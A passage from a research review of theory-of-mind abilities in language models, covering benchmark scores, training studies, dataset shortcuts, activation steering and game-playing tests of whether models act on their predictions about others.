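| Qwen, OpenToM | 40.5 | 60.4 | 42.3 | 40.5 |
| GPT-oss, OpenToM | 35.6 | 28.9 | 27.8 | 36.0 |
| Llama, DynToM | 19.7 | 32.6 | 30.4 | 20.7 |
| Qwen, DynToM | 35.7 | 39.9 | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| GPT-oss, DynToM | 13.0 | 13.3 | 13.6 | 13.2 |

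An answered example about a story can reveal a fact that the next question depends on. For instance, knowing where one character thinks an object is can narrow down where another character might think it is. That would explain why Llama's gain on HiToM shrank from 18.9 points to 1.1 when the examples came from other stories, and why Qwen's gain on OpenToM shrank from 19.9 points to 1.8. Much of the improvement on these two tests probably reflects extra information about the story rather than better use of what the model had already inferred.

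The comparison of weight updates has the same weakness, because only training with the answer loss showed the model answers about the story. On HiToM, the answer loss beat the next-token loss by 13.0 points for Llama and 15.7 for GPT-oss. Updating the weights with the answer loss did help GPT-oss more than putting examples in the prompt, so the better way to use the answers depends on the model.

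On DynToM, Llama kept most of its gain from solved examples when the examples came from other stories, which suggests that it had learned something about how to handle the questions. Each DynToM story has five scenarios, and Saxena and colleagues tested the models with a table of the correct mental states and actions for every scenario in the prompt. Overall accuracy was 42.2% for Qwen, 22.0% for Llama and 14.5% for GPT-oss, while guessing would score about 14%. Qwen had already reached 38.4% with a table it filled in itself, so correcting the entries added less than four points. Llama did better with four solved examples than with the correct table.

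All three models have between 7 and 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and all the tests are multiple-choice. The study therefore can't show how large the gap is in frontier models, or in answers a model has to write itself. Saxena and colleagues also warn that when a model does better with help, this doesn't prove it already had the knowledge.

### Longer training and its shortcuts

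The adapter in that study learned from at most a few questions before it was reset, whereas permanent training can use thousands. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) built ExploreToM, a program that searches for sequences of events about which a given model answers questions badly. A language model then turns the events into natural-sounding stories. Training Llama 3.1 8B on these stories raised its accuracy on ToMi by 27 points. But ExploreToM's stories are built mainly from moved objects and absent characters, as ToMi's are. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) warned more generally that researchers mostly test such models on questions very similar to the training data.

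*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), first known as ToM-RL, compared two kinds of training on the same 3,200 questions. The set had 2,000 HiToM-style questions up to the third order and 1,200 questions from ExploreToM. In reinforcement learning, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, while in supervised training they learned to give the correct answers without any reasoning. The held-out tests included fourth-order questions, ToMi, and ExploreToM stories rewritten as natural prose.

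| Qwen2.5 model | Training | Fourth-order | ToMi | Rewritten ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | None | 23.8 | 29.4 | 55.0 |
| 0.5B | Reinforcement | 85.8 | 54.3 | 72.6 |
| 0.5B | Answers only | 88.2 | 77.8 | 69.9 |
| 3B | None | 27.5 | 47.8 | 49.8 |
| 3B | Reinforcement | 88.2 | 80.2 | 78.1 |
| 3B | Answers only | 92.7 | 79.6 | 75.0 |
| 7B | None | 28.8 | 54.7 | 45.4 |
| 7B | Reinforcement | 82.8 | 74.0 | 74.8 |
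| 7B | Answers only | 94.0 | 80.9 | 78.0 |

After training, a 0.5B-parameter model answered over 85% of the fourth-order questions correctly, compared with 46.2% for GPT-4o. As the 1.5B model's accuracy on HiToM rose from 40.7% to 79.2%, its responses became 88% shorter and often just repeated the answer.

The larger models' reasoning contained some useful information. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the reasoning of a long-context 7B model, its fourth-order score rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. The score still rose to 77.3% when they removed the reasoning's concluding sentence. But supervised training without any reasoning worked about as well as reinforcement learning, so Lu and colleagues concluded that these tests may not require a model to reason through anyone's mental state.

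Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a rule that would produce such results. To answer a HiToM question about where Jackson thinks Benjamin thinks the corn is, a model can ignore Benjamin and say where the corn was when Jackson left the room. This rule correctly answers 95% of all HiToM questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order ones. Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in four of the eight story sets they checked: HiToM, ToMi, FANToM and ExploreToM. Lu and colleagues had used three of these four for training and testing.

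### Does the skill transfer?

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B on every combination of HiToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, with 900 questions from each set. The seven trained models scored 56.9% to 61.8% on OpenToM, which was not used in training. Before this training, the model scored 59.2%. With about 600 test questions, those differences are all within the margin of error.

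The skill didn't even carry over to another question format. Training on FANToM's yes-or-no questions raised the model's accuracy on them from 27.0% to 91.5%. But when it had to list everyone who knew a fact or could answer a question, its score fell from 43.0% to 40.9%, even though the conversations were of the same kind. On HiToM, training on the first three orders produced scores of 73.3%, 77.5%, 86.7% and 94.2% on orders one to four, so the model did best on what should have been the hardest questions. A shortcut that works best at higher orders would produce this pattern.

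Zhong and colleagues got better transfer from the same 7B model by changing the training data. Reinforcement learning with reasoning on ExploreToM raised its ExploreToM score from 62.0% to 94.3% but lowered its HiToM score from 43.6% to 35.3%. The same method on OpenToM, where they had found no shortcuts, gave gains on two other sets:

| Training on OpenToM | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 62.0 |
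| Answers only | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Reinforcement, with reasoning | 70.4 | 71.0 |

The larger gain is on a set with known shortcuts, so the 2.9-point gain on ToMATO is the cleaner evidence. The benefit of reasoning was clearer within OpenToM. Training only on first-order questions raised accuracy on second-order questions from 45.7% to 74.3% with reinforcement learning and to 65.3% with supervised training. Zhong and colleagues also made small edits that reversed the correct answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". These edits lowered accuracy by 7.9 points for the model trained with reinforcement learning and by 17.1 points for the supervised model. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a small model something beyond the trained format, but the gain on an unrelated test was small.

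### Training and the applied questions

Most of these tests cover only what people believe. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) addressed the step from belief to action by training models to write a short rule before answering, for example that if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte. Accuracy across four story sets and five Qwen2.5 models averaged 45.5% without training, 67.0% after reinforcement learning with free reasoning, and 74.2% after reinforcement learning with rules.

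The rules themselves may contribute little to the rule-writing models' advantage over free reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, these models had a warm-up on up to 100 examples per story set, with rules written by GPT-5 mini. Without the warm-up, the advantage was only 0.84 points. The reward also didn't depend on whether a rule made sense. One small model wrote that if Noah enters the patio, he will enter the bucket, and then correctly answered that Noah would look in the bucket.

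Rules helped the larger models little on BigToM, the story set that includes questions about actions. The 7B model scored 93.1% with rules, 92.8% with free reasoning and 91.2% after training on answers alone. These scores combine questions about beliefs and actions, so they don't show whether the gap between inferring and using beliefs narrowed. Oh and colleagues also trained a separate model for each story set, so the results don't show whether training on one set helps with another.

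*Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) did use the two-sentence stories as a held-out test. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on 700 difficult multiple-choice questions, which experts had designed to defeat shortcuts, partly by changing what a character could have perceived. One version rewarded only correct answers in the right format. The full version also rewarded reasoning that moved from social cues to mental states and goals, stayed true to the story and avoided repetition. The table gives the 8B model's scores on the held-out tests.

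| Test | Before training | Answer reward only | Full rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence stories | 61.8 | 94.3 | 96.8 |
| MotiveBench (motives) | 68.8 | 88.9 | 87.6 |
| HiToM (nested beliefs) | 55.0 | 62.3 | 70.8 |
| EmoBench (emotions) | 59.2 | 69.7 | 70.1 |
| TactfulToM (white lies) | 46.6 | 48.6 | 50.8 |
| SocialIQA (social common sense) | 77.3 | 77.7 | 77.5 |

The score for the two-sentence stories combines the different kinds of question. If each kind counts equally, an average of 96.8% means the model got at least 90% right on behavior questions and on judgment questions. No other training study shows nearly as much improvement on applied questions. Training with the answer reward alone gave about 93% of the gain, so the choice of training questions mattered far more than the supervision of the reasoning.

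Questions about what characters could have perceived may also have taught the model to assume that the characters are ignorant, although its gains on motives and emotions suggest that it learned more than that.

Wu and colleagues also report scores for larger models, which appear to have been given a belief reminder. GPT-4o's average of 73.6% almost exactly matches its average with the reminder in the original study. With this help and no further training, o3's score rose from 76.4% to 96.7% and GPT-5's from 73.6% to 99.2%. If we again assume equal weights, GPT-5 must have answered at least 97% of the behavior questions and at least 97% of the judgment questions correctly.

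## What a gain from help shows about latent ability

GPT-5 missed many of the applied questions about the two-sentence stories without help, but almost none with what appears to have been a belief reminder. It is tempting to conclude that GPT-5 had a latent capacity, meaning an ability that a model has but doesn't show under ordinary prompting. The argument goes like this:

1. The model worked out for itself what the person knows.
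2. The help added no fact that the model lacked.
3. With the help, the model answered more applied questions correctly.
4. Therefore the model could already use what it had worked out, and ordinary prompting failed to bring this out.

This conclusion is close to the latent-competence hypothesis of Saxena and colleagues, who urge caution in interpreting both gains and failures. Errors that remain after help don't prove that a model lacks the ability, because another kind of help might remove them.

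### Where the belief and the facts come from

A high mental-state score doesn't guarantee that a model inferred anything. In *SimpleToM*, the right answer to every mental-state question is "No", so a model that tends to say "No" when asked whether somebody is aware of something strange would score close to 100%. The smallest models' results suggest this happens. Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% on mental state, while the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored 62.1%. The 1B model is probably just readier to answer "No", not better at inferring what people are aware of, especially as it got only 22.1% of the behavior questions right.

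GPT-4o's 95.6% may have a different source, but we can't tell from the score alone. We would also need to test the model on stories about people who do know.

Whether the help added a fact depends on the kind of help. A solved example contains a correct answer that the model didn't produce. A belief reminder contains only the model's own answer, but its question also indicates which person and fact matter. A student who solves a geometry problem after a teacher mentions Pythagoras knew the theorem but not when to use it. The awareness prompt gives fewer hints than the reminder, so gains from it are better evidence of an existing ability.

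A reminder does not seem to make the applied question so easy that any model would get it right. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), models had to choose a strategic action that depended on what others knew about the contents of a container. Telling them outright who knew what let the capable models choose correctly, but it brought no consistent improvement in six of the seven weakest. On the items that contrasted true and false beliefs, the weak models' average rose from 42.9% to 50.2%, with a margin of error of more than 20 points. They could follow the text, since each answered a factual check question correctly in at least 175 of 180 trials. Two of them fell below chance, apparently because they misread the list of who knew what as an answer key.

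Choosing a suitable action based on a stated belief is therefore a separate ability, and some models lack it. A model that gains a lot from a reminder must be able to use the information in some way, but how generally it can do so is not yet known.

### Considering a belief and reasoning from it

*Mind Your Theory* (2024) separates two steps that most tests combine: deciding whether to consider mental states at all, and reasoning correctly about them. On two existing benchmarks, the decision was easy for models, possibly because of how such benchmarks phrase their questions. A model asked where Sophia thinks an object is doesn't need to decide whether her beliefs matter, but a model asked what Mary will do at the cashier has to decide whether Mary's do.

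A formula can illustrate how the two steps might combine, though no study has measured its terms. Let p be the share of stories in which a model considers what the person knows, a its accuracy in those stories, and b its accuracy in the rest:

unaided accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Solving for p gives:

p = (unaided accuracy − b) / (a − b)

Suppose that a reminder makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet consider the person's knowledge every time. Its scores with a reminder can then serve as a, which is 0.969 for behavior and 0.841 for judgment. Suppose also that it always answers wrongly when it doesn't consider what the person knows, so that b is 0:

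behavior: p = 0.670 / 0.969 = 0.69

judgment: p = 0.249 / 0.841 = 0.30

On these assumptions, Sonnet considered the person's knowledge in about 69% of the stories when predicting behavior and in about 30% when judging it. But a model could sometimes be right without considering the person's knowledge, for instance because people usually pay at a cashier, and the estimates fall as b rises.

| Assumed b | p for behavior | p for judgment |
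|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | −0.09 |

The share p can't be negative, so b can't be 0.3 for judgment. At most, b can be 0.249, Sonnet's unaided score. At that value p would be zero, meaning Sonnet never considers what the person knows.

The formula also shows that Sonnet can't have noticed Mary's ignorance while reading the story and then used it to answer whichever question followed. If it had, p would be the same for both questions, and a p of 0.69 would produce a judgment score of at least 58%. Sonnet scored 24.9%. Either the judgment question is less likely to make Sonnet consider what Mary knows, or the reminded score is a poor guide to how well Sonnet reasons without a reminder.

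The second possibility is a problem for the illustration, which assumes that Sonnet reasons as well when it considers a belief unprompted as when the prompt states the belief, and that the stories in which it does so are no easier than the others. For GPT-4o, the estimate of p depends heavily on the choice of a. With b at 0, p is 0.36 if a is its judgment score with a reminder (0.422), and 0.16 if a is its score with the reminder and the awareness prompt (0.947). GPT-4o's unaided score is also compatible with a p of 1 and an a of 0.153, which would mean that it always considers what the person knows but nearly always reasons badly from it. That would be a limit on capacity, and accuracy scores alone can't distinguish it from a failure to consider the belief.

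Individual answers show that both failures happen. In the story about the snake in the toolbox, GPT-4o never checked whether the neighbor knew it was there. In the story about the spider bite, Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked whether the coworker knew but still judged the coworker unfairly. Counting such cases over many stories would give a better estimate of p than the formula can.

### A rule that would produce the same scores

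The main alternative explanation to latent capacity is that the help triggers a simple rule, which is to choose the ordinary action and call it reasonable whenever the prompt mentions that somebody isn't aware of something. Because everyone in the two-sentence stories is unaware, this rule would score 100% with correct reminders. Jev's behavior predictions fit the rule well, since all 200 stayed the same when Chung and colleagues replaced Jev's own answers with a fixed "No".

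The rule is reasonable, since people who don't know about the mold do pay for the chips. But to use beliefs, a model also needs to know what people do when they are aware of the problem, which the rule doesn't cover.

Testing for that half requires a matched story. Suppose Mary sees the mold through a clear lid before she walks to the cashier. She now knows about it and will probably report it, and paying without mentioning it would be odd. Only Mary's knowledge differs between the two stories, but that changes all three answers. A model should get credit for the pair only if it answers both versions correctly. The table shows what different strategies would score on the behavior question.

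| Strategy | Mary doesn't know | Mary knows | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use what Mary knows | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always choose the ordinary action | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always answer from the reader's knowledge | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Guess | 50 | 50 | 25 |

In *SimpleToM*, Gu and colleagues defend including only people who are unaware. If Mary knows about the mold, a model that ignores her beliefs and answers from the facts gives the same answer as one that reasons about them, so the story doesn't test theory of mind. That is correct for a single story, but the objection doesn't apply to a pair of stories in which Mary knows about the mold in one and not in the other. A model that ignores her beliefs gives the same answer to both and gets one wrong.

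Without help, most models answered as if Mary knew, so they would probably do well on the versions in which she does. Testing whether they still do well with a reminder or an awareness prompt would be more informative. The two-sentence stories don't allow that test, and they weren't among the eight story sets that Zhong and colleagues checked for shortcuts. In the four sets where they found one, the shortcut scored more than 10% higher than GPT-4o without any reasoning about minds. Questions about people's intentions were harder to answer by a shortcut than questions that require only keeping track of objects.

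### People who know

*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduced BigToM, which does have matched versions of its stories. In one story, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's latte, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one version. Separate questions cover what she believes is in the pitcher and what she will do. She will go back to the fridge for oat milk if she saw the swap, and otherwise she will make the latte with what is in the pitcher.

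Gandhi and colleagues count a false-belief answer as a success only if the model also gets the true-belief version right. Otherwise a model that didn't realize the milk had changed would seem to understand what Noor believes. The table gives GPT-4's scores on stories that don't state Noor's initial belief.

| Question and help | Person knows | Person doesn't know | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, no help | 99 | 98 | 97 |
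| Action, no help | 98 | 81 | 79 |
| Action, step-by-step prompt | 99 | 88 | 87 |
| Action, one solved example | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Action, solved example with reasoning | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-4 had a gap of 18 points between inferring beliefs and using them, even with this stricter scoring. The step-by-step prompt closed 44% of it:

(87 − 79) / (97 − 79) = 8 / 18 = 44%

One solved example closed the gap completely. The example was a question about the belief of a person who didn't know the relevant fact. If GPT-4 had learned from it to treat everybody as ignorant, it would have done worse on questions about people who did know, but it got all of those right. This is the best evidence so far that help can bring out a real ability to use beliefs. Jeon and Lee's later prompt also supports this, since it raised scores on false beliefs without lowering scores on true ones.

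This evidence has limits. BigToM states whether Noor sees the swap, whereas a reader of the two-sentence stories has to infer what Mary can see. GPT-4 also wrote the BigToM stories, although Gandhi and colleagues found that it scored comparably on a set written by Claude 2. They warn that the gain from the solved example with reasoning may not reflect better theory of mind, because a model can answer most of the questions by imitating the example's template. BigToM also has no judgment questions, on which the gap was largest.

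An average gain can also hide losses on some kinds of task. Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, wrote classic false-belief tasks and altered versions of them by hand. Accuracy fell steeply on the altered versions for every model they tested. Step-by-step prompting improved accuracy overall but lowered it for some kinds of alteration.

### The effect of the word "thinks"

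*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports a more serious problem. The study tested 17 models on 192 versions of 12 stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. In half of the versions, the main character sees the move. The model then completes a sentence, either "X thinks the book is in the ..." or "X goes to get the book from the ...". The location to which it assigns the higher probability counts as its answer. The stories mention the two locations in varying order, so a model can't succeed by always picking the last one mentioned.

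The two sentences correspond closely to a mental-state question and a behavior question. The table gives the scores for OLMo 2 at the end of pre-training, before it learned to follow instructions. Each score is based on 48 versions. OLMo 2 is a family of models whose training data is public, and the researchers checked that the stories weren't in that data.

| OLMo 2 size | Doesn't know, "thinks" | Doesn't know, "goes" | Knows, "thinks" | Knows, "goes" |
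|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 29.2 | 25.0 | 75.0 | 77.1 |
| 7B | 56.2 | 4.2 | 68.8 | 100.0 |
| 13B | 93.8 | 54.2 | 18.8 | 89.6 |
| 32B | 97.9 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 75.0 |

If the test had included only characters who had not seen the move, the 13B model would have shown the familiar gap, with 93.8% for stating the belief and 54.2% for predicting the action. But when the character had seen the move, the model completed "thinks" correctly in only 18.8% of cases. Its average over both kinds of character was 56.3% on beliefs and 71.9% on actions, so the gap is reversed. The 32B model also averaged higher on actions (79.2%) than on beliefs (66.7%).

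Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace this to how people use the verb. Somebody who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" usually doubts that Bo went, or knows that he didn't, because otherwise "knows" would be more natural. A model trained on text could learn that "thinks" tends to introduce something false, and so name the wrong location for the book whatever the character saw. Across the 17 models, the larger ones were more accurate on false beliefs but less accurate on true ones. Adults also find these true-belief stories slightly harder than the false-belief ones, but the difference is much smaller than it is for the models.

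One of the 13B model's results in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) is even harder to explain if the model tracks what people know. The question was about the character who had moved the object and so must know where it is. When the sentence began with something like "Marta thinks", the model still favored the old location. The only other model to make this error was Pythia 14M, which is about a thousand times smaller.

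The mental-state question in the two-sentence stories is whether Mary is "aware" of the mold. Unlike "thinks", "aware" implies that there really is mold, so the finding may not apply directly. But it does show that a high score on questions about people who don't know something can come partly from the wording.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues then tested what caused the answers by changing the internal activity of OLMo 2 7B after instruction training:

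1. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they used "thinks" or an action verb.
2. They subtracted the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) for one prompt from those for the other. This gave a "think vector".
3. They added the vector to the activations for a new story, or subtracted it from them. The vector always came from the other 11 scenarios, so it contained nothing about the new one.

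In the middle layers, adding the vector to a "goes" prompt made the model more accurate about characters who hadn't seen the move and less accurate about those who had. Subtracting it did the opposite. The one exception was that adding the vector to a "thinks" prompt lowered accuracy about a character who hadn't seen the move.

This experiment is close to a counterexample to the argument for latent capacity. The vector raised accuracy on false-belief stories without adding any fact about who saw what, but the gain came from a general push towards answers in which belief and reality differ. A reminder or an awareness prompt might work partly in the same way. The BigToM results suggest that this can't be the full explanation for GPT-4, since such a push would have lowered its scores on stories in which the person knows the truth. Kouwenhoven and colleagues think learned patterns can help or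 hinder whatever real reasoning there is, and they don't conclude that models lack theory of mind.

### One understanding of people or several

If help brings out an ability to use beliefs, that ability should work in more than one kind of situation. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests for this. It treats a theory of mind as a single causal model of how mental states produce behavior, used both to predict what people will do and to explain what they did. A language model's theory needn't resemble a human one, but it should stay the same across situations.

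In the first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each container holds, and he likes at least one of the two fruits. Muchovej and colleagues asked GPT-4o which container he would open for each of the 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents, and recorded the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket".

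GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with a set of rules that combined Jason's beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking than with simpler rules that left one of these out. This is some evidence that GPT-4o can use beliefs well, but the setting isn't demanding, because the box is the right prediction in 85% of cases.

The second setting has the same logical structure as the first, and each situation in it matches one of Jason's. A visitor to a film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, and has beliefs about whether each is action, romance or both. GPT-4o's predictions again agreed best with the full set of rules, but less closely than in the first setting. If it had used one causal model for both settings, its predictions for matching situations should have been almost perfectly correlated, but the correlation was 0.48.

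Muchovej and colleagues also reversed the task, giving GPT-4o an action and asking for the mental states behind it. The correlation between the two settings was 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires and 0.39 when GPT-4o had to infer both at once. Finally, they checked each inference against GPT-4o's own predictions. If it inferred that Jason walked to the basket because he dislikes oranges, it should also predict that a Jason who dislikes oranges would walk to the basket. Any explanation that met this condition counted, however strange. GPT-4o still fell short of the near-perfect agreement that a single model would produce.

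Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions are unrelated to its inferences about mental states, which is a stronger claim than imperfect agreement supports. They also compared GPT-4o with rules rather than with people, who might not treat a wait of an hour and a half exactly like a walk across a room. They tested one model from May 2024, which answered without written reasoning or a reminder. Such help might have made it more consistent.

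BigToM gives some reason to doubt that it would. When GPT-4 had to infer a person's belief from an action, it got both versions of a story right only 40% of the time, and 38% with a step-by-step prompt. A solved example raised this to 53%. People also found the task hard, scoring 82% on true beliefs and 72% on false ones. GPT-4 was therefore much more reliable at predicting an action from a belief than at inferring a belief from an action.

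So for the two-sentence stories, a gain in one setting is weak evidence about others. Behavior scores already varied widely between settings such as medicines and groceries, as they would if a model had learned separately what people do in each.

### What reinforcement learning adds

A similar dispute concerns reasoning-trained models. Reinforcement learning might give a model new abilities, or it might only make the model use existing ones more reliably. Yue and colleagues argued for the second view in 2025, mainly on the basis of mathematics and programming problems. They let models try each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model has a chance q of success on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

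1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts would solve it at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time. Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and often overtook them. Training had apparently made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Critics have replied that some of the original models' successes are correct answers reached by luck after faulty reasoning, and that longer training can produce solutions the original model doesn't find.

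Repeated sampling can't show whether a model already had the ability that most theory-of-mind tests measure. On a question with two options, a model that guesses will be right at least once in ten attempts 99.9% of the time. Researchers would need open-ended questions, or matched stories where a model has to get both versions right in the same attempt.

The existing evidence is mixed. The robustness that de Haan and colleagues found fits the view that training makes existing abilities more reliable, since Claude without thinking often corrected itself when asked to explain. But Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that reasoning training, while improving overall accuracy, made models less robust in one respect, because their accuracy depended more on whether the sentence used "thinks" and on whether the character had seen the move. Ordinary instruction training had partly reduced this dependence.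 The results may be compatible, since de Haan and colleagues let the models reason before they answered, whereas Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared next-word probabilities, which left no room to reason.

Training can also teach a model a shortcut, which is neither a new ability nor better use of an old one. Zhong and colleagues describe a model trained by reinforcement learning that used the HiToM shortcut on a fourth-order question, answering from what one character had seen. They warn that training on such questions creates a false sense of theory of mind.

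### Whether written reasoning determines the answer

Reading what a model writes before it answers can settle these questions only if the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that the answer depends on it. *SimpleToM* notes that earlier research had found explanations that were flawed, long-winded or unfaithful.

A direct test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. Some experiments suggest that the answer depends heavily on the written reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues inserted irrelevant predictions into GPT-4's reasoning, it did worse than with no help. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini another model's reasoning, it did far better. Nickel and colleagues compared models' reasoning with the valid ways of solving each task and measured how far the answers followed from that reasoning. They found that step-by-step prompting improved accuracy in a mostly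 faithful way.

Other cases suggest the opposite. One of the small models that Oh and colleagues trained answered correctly after writing its nonsensical rule about a patio and a bucket, so its answer didn't come from a sensible rule about people.

Even faithful reasoning explains only the answer that follows it. What GPT-4o wrote about the venomous snake may well have influenced its choice of animal control the second time. But it doesn't explain why the model had already chosen animal control when it could answer only with a letter, and most of the gap between inferring and using beliefs comes from letter-only answers.

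## Choosing actions that depend on what others believe

Most of the applied questions so far were about characters, such as whether Mary will pay for the chips. An assistant also has to choose its own actions based on what the people around it know. Thinking for Doing came close to testing this, but the model only had to name the person who needed information. In the studies below, models play games, do household tasks with partners who lack information, and advise users who have misunderstood a problem. They have to act on other people's beliefs, but they don't have to change those beliefs, as they would in persuasion or deception.

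### Predicting rock without playing paper

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent's behavior or state its beliefs, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own actions to that agent. Psychologists can usually assume that a person who predicts someone's next move will use the prediction, but Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume this of language models.

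The main example is rock-paper-scissors. A model plays 100 rounds against a program that always makes the same move, and each prompt lists all the earlier rounds. If the program always plays rock, the model should predict rock within a few rounds and keep playing paper. Several models predicted rock almost every time but chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often.

Riemer and colleagues measure the two abilities separately. The literal measure compares the partner's actions a₁ to a_T over T rounds with the model's predictions â₁ to â_T:

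literal loss = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

The function φ converts actions into whatever the test is about, such as intentions, and D measures how far apart the two results are. In these games, φ leaves the actions unchanged, and D is the percentage of wrong predictions.

The functional measure is regret, the reward a player misses by not responding in the best possible way. If r*ₜ is the best response's reward in round t and rₜ is the model's:

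regret per round = (1/T) × Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who always wins has a regret of 0, and one who moves at random has a regret of about 1. The researchers also calculated the regret of an imaginary player who always makes the best reply to the model's predictions. If the model has a much higher regret than this player, it isn't making good use of its predictions.

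| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it followed them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 70B played about as well as a random player, although its predictions were almost perfect. The learning program, which only keeps a table of past rounds, played far better.

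An even mix of moves is the textbook strategy for this game because no opponent can exploit it. The models may have followed it when they should have adapted to an opponent who never changes. They also needed little insight into the opponent to predict its moves. The researchers obtained the predictions by comparing the probabilities of possible next moves in a running record, and a language model can continue "rock, rock, rock" without representing an opponent. Mixtral's accuracy dropped from 96.7% to 59.6% when it had to answer a question about the opponent's move in a set format.

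### Giving the model its own prediction

Riemer and colleagues tried several kinds of help. In one, which works like a belief reminder, they asked the model for a prediction, put it into the prompt and then asked for a move. In another, they gave the model the partner's actual next move.

The table shows regret per round for rock-paper-scissors and for Battle of the Sexes, a game in which the players score only if they choose the same option. One option gives the model 10 points and its partner 7, and the other gives the reverse. The partner again made the same move every round.

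| Help | Mixtral, rock-paper-scissors | Llama 3 70B, rock-paper-scissors | Llama 3 70B, Battle of the Sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.44 | 1.39 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 0.65 | 0.21 | 2.48 |
| Step-by-step prompt with three examples | not tested | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Its own prediction | 0.64 | 0.38 | 3.44 |
| The partner's actual move | not tested | 0.24 | 1.34 |
| The actual move and an instruction to maximize points | not tested | 0.15 | 0.79 |

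Step-by-step prompting reduced regret in rock-paper-scissors but nearly doubled it for Llama 3 in Battle of the Sexes. Supplying the prediction had a similarly mixed effect. Mixtral's supplied predictions were 92.0% correct, and following them would have cost it only 0.12 points a round. We can calculate the share of the gap closed as before, using regret instead of accuracy:

(0.88 − 0.64) / (0.88 − 0.12) = 0.24 / 0.76 = 32%

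Even this gain may not have come from the content of the predictions. When the researchers gave Mixtral predictions that were 58.7% correct, its regret was 0.68, almost the same as with the better ones. Llama 3's regret was lower with predictions that were 63.5% correct (0.26) than with predictions that were 93.1% correct (0.38). If the models had relied on the predictions, more accurate ones should have lowered their regret.

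Part of the problem was working out the best reply. In the Llama 3 tests, the researchers replaced "rock", "paper" and "scissors" with arbitrary letters, so the model had to find the winning move in a list of payoffs. When they gave it the partner's actual move but removed the record of earlier rounds, its regret was 1.28, worse than random play. When they kept the record but removed the payoffs, its regret was 0.10. Llama 3 could apparently repeat a move that had won before, but it could not reliably work out the winning move from the payoffs. This was a failure to plan, since the model had already been given the partner's move.

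The study also includes the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but against an unchanging partner, that game is a weak test of whether models use their predictions. Betraying the partner scores higher whatever the partner does, so the best move doesn't depend on the prediction.

### A trained model that plays better than it predicts

Riemer and colleagues also tested a reasoning-trained model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Some of its partners always made the same move. Others responded to the model's previous move, playing the move that beats it in rock-paper-scissors and copying it in Battle of the Sexes.

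| Game and partner | Correct predictions | Regret if it followed them | Actual regret | Learning program's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, same move | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, reacts | 38.6% | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Battle of the Sexes, same move | 97.2% | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Battle of the Sexes, reacts | 94.5% | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

In rock-paper-scissors against an unchanging partner, the model won at least 92% of rounds but correctly predicted the partner's move in only 63.7%. Acting on a wrong prediction ties or loses the round, which scores 1 or 2 points less than a win. With an average shortfall of 1.5 points, following the predictions would have given a regret of 0.363 × 1.5 = 0.54, but the model's actual regret was 0.07.

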